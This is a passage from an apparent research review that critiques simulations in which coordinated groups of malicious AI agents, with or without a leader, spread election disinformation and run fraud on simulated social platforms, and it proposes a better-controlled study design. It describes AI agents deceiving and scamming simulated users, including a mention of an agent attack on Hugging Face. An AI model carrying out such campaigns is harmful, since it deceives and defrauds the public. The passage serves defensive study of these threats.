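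People's engagement and beliefs can also change by different amounts, as they did in the experiments on labels for AI-generated images. The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 shows how large this gap might be. Ren and colleagues cite Eady and colleagues' 2023 study of the campaign when they describe election interference as a large-scale harm that coordinated groups cause. But the research that Schroeder and colleagues summarise detected no effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of the content. If a campaign's posts received 1,000 views on a platform with 10,000 users, and those views were equally concentrated, 100 people would account for 700 of them. The other 9,900 would share 300, so at least 9,600 people would have seen none of the posts.

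Ren and colleagues' random network spreads exposure far more evenly because it connects each user to about ten malicious agents, so it probably exaggerates how many people a campaign of that size would reach. The Russian case does not prove that such campaigns are harmless, because a study can miss small effects and the Russian campaign had no AI agents that could hold a conversation with each target.

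Laboratory studies in which language models changed people's beliefs suggest that conversation could help a campaign influence people. But participants in those studies had agreed to read what the model wrote, whereas a real campaign must first get people's attention. The laboratory studies measure persuasion and the simulations measure engagement in a feed, so neither shows how many people a real campaign would both engage and persuade.

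Fraud is easier to measure because the payment is itself the harm. However, the population fraud rate counts a victim who loses $10 the same as one who loses their savings, so a group that defrauded fewer people could take more money.

### What the simulated platforms leave out

The simulated groups run without supervision, but in the campaigns that AI companies have exposed, people chose the targets and made most of the important decisions. A human operator can redirect a leaderless group that has drifted from its goal, or replace a leader that keeps misreading the figures. Either kind of group could perform better with a competent operator, and comparing unsupervised groups may not show which kind would improve more.

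None of the simulations measures harm per dollar, which an operator choosing between centralised and decentralised coordination would care about. Operators pay for their agents' computing, and the two structures require different amounts of reading. If each of 100 peers reads a note from every other peer, the group reads 9,900 notes per round. If a leader reads 99 reports and sends each member an order, the group reads 198 messages. With ten agents, the figures are 90 and 18. Peers can narrow this gap by reading fewer notes or sharing a summary.

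Each malicious account in Ren and colleagues' simulation starts with about 100 connections. On a real platform, an operator has to create or buy accounts, pass any identity checks, and attract followers before reaching many people. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully account for platform governance or regulation. These omissions almost certainly make both centralised and decentralised groups look more effective than they would be in practice.

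**Action outside the platform.** The fraud simulation excluded tools and any activity outside the platform, so its scammers could not build a fake bank website or telephone a victim. This restriction tends to lower the estimate of harm. It could also hide an advantage of having leaders, because a scam that combines a website, a phone call and several accounts needs more planning than one that uses only messages.

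Half of the public in the election simulation opposed the campaign, but no rival group was organising them. Real campaigns compete for attention with opponents, advertisers, journalists and other scammers. This competition could favour groups with a leader if they need to respond quickly to a rival's story, or groups of peers that explore if they need to find an audience the rival has missed.

Most of the models in these studies were small or are now well over a year old. Stronger agents would probably do more harm overall, but whether centralised or decentralised groups would do more is much harder to predict, since better models could improve both a leader's planning and the members' judgement. Stronger agents may also make the two kinds of group harder to tell apart, as in the Hugging Face attack, where agents without an appointed leader produced several temporary ones.

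These omissions bias the results in different directions, so nobody can correct for them just by raising or lowering the estimates.

### The case for simulating anyway

Researchers who use these simulations can argue that the alternatives are worse. Nobody could ethically release 100 malicious agents on a real platform to test whether they do more harm with a leader. Yang and colleagues note that experiments on whole social systems are expensive and sometimes impossible, which is why scientists have long used simulations to study subjects such as misinformation.

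In a simulation, researchers can run the same population twice, changing only one feature of the malicious group, and read every message. Real campaigns differ in aims, skill, funding and luck all at once, and investigators see only the ones that get caught. If a simulated group does much better once its members can talk privately, researchers know that something about the private channel caused the improvement in that simulation.

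This is a good defence of using simulations to develop and test explanations, but it applies only when researchers use the control available to them. They lose part of that advantage if they compare two groups when one may have had more information than the other. Control inside the simulation also does not help to estimate how much harm to expect outside it.

Simulations can also help find problems before they occur. A platform can look for the tactics that agents invented in a simulation without knowing how common they will be. Checking often takes few resources, and the simulation was useful if even a few of the tactics turn up.

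### A more convincing study

A better comparison would separate a leader's orders from the information that members share. That takes four kinds of group.

| | Members choose their own tasks | A leader assigns tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Members see each other's results and advice** | Peers who learn from one another | A leader whose members also learn from one another |
| **Members see only their own feeds and results** | Agents who share only a goal | A leader who alone sees the whole group's results |

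Comparing the two groups in a row would show the effect of orders when members have equal information, and comparing the two in a column would show the effect of sharing. Ren and colleagues may have compared the top-left group with the bottom-right one, which differ in both orders and sharing. All four groups should have the same computing budget and start from the same populations, networks and posts.

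The number of runs should depend on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations requires about 16/*d*² runs per group. That is 16 runs for a difference of one standard deviation and 64 for half a standard deviation. A study with ten runs, the number Ren and colleagues used, would often fail to detect differences smaller than about 1.3 standard deviations.

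Researchers should also vary the models that play the malicious agents and the public separately. Testing three models for each role with four kinds of group, and running each combination 16 times, would take 576 runs. Orlando and colleagues report that each step of their election simulation took about an hour, so a run of 50 steps took about 50 hours. At that speed, 576 runs would take more than three years on one such computing system. Faster models and more machines would shorten this, but computing time is still a real obstacle. Ye and colleagues accept that no single study can test everything, and recommend starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim. For claims about leaders and peers, these probably include the layout of the orders, the feed, and the model that plays the public.

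Researchers could calibrate the simulation with records of campaigns that platforms or investigators have verified, as Orlando and colleagues plan to do. They could use half of the campaigns to set the users' activity, connections and responses, then test whether the simulation predicts how far the other half spread. Data on leaderless campaigns would be scarce, since most exposed campaigns had central direction. If the simulation passed this test only for centralised campaigns, its predictions about leaderless ones would remain untested.

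The researchers should publish their predictions before running the study. Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" on which researchers state their claim, the design changes they will test, and the results that would uphold the claim. For example, they might predict that peers will get at least 10% more re-shares than a leader's group with the same information, in at least eight of the nine combinations of models. If the result held only on some kinds of network, they would have to narrow the claim. If it changed with the prompt's layout, they would have to report that it depended on how they built the simulation.

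A small experiment could test whether the kind of group that did more harm to simulated users also does more harm to people, which language models alone cannot establish. Consenting adults could use a closed, imitation social network about a fictional town, where some accounts belonged to AI agents with a leader and others to AI agents without one. The researchers could ask participants what they believed about the town's water before and after, check again a week later, and explain the deception at the end. To test fraud, they could give participants a small sum to keep if they did not fall for a scam. People who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, so the experiment could compare the two kinds of group but not estimate how often the public would be deceived.
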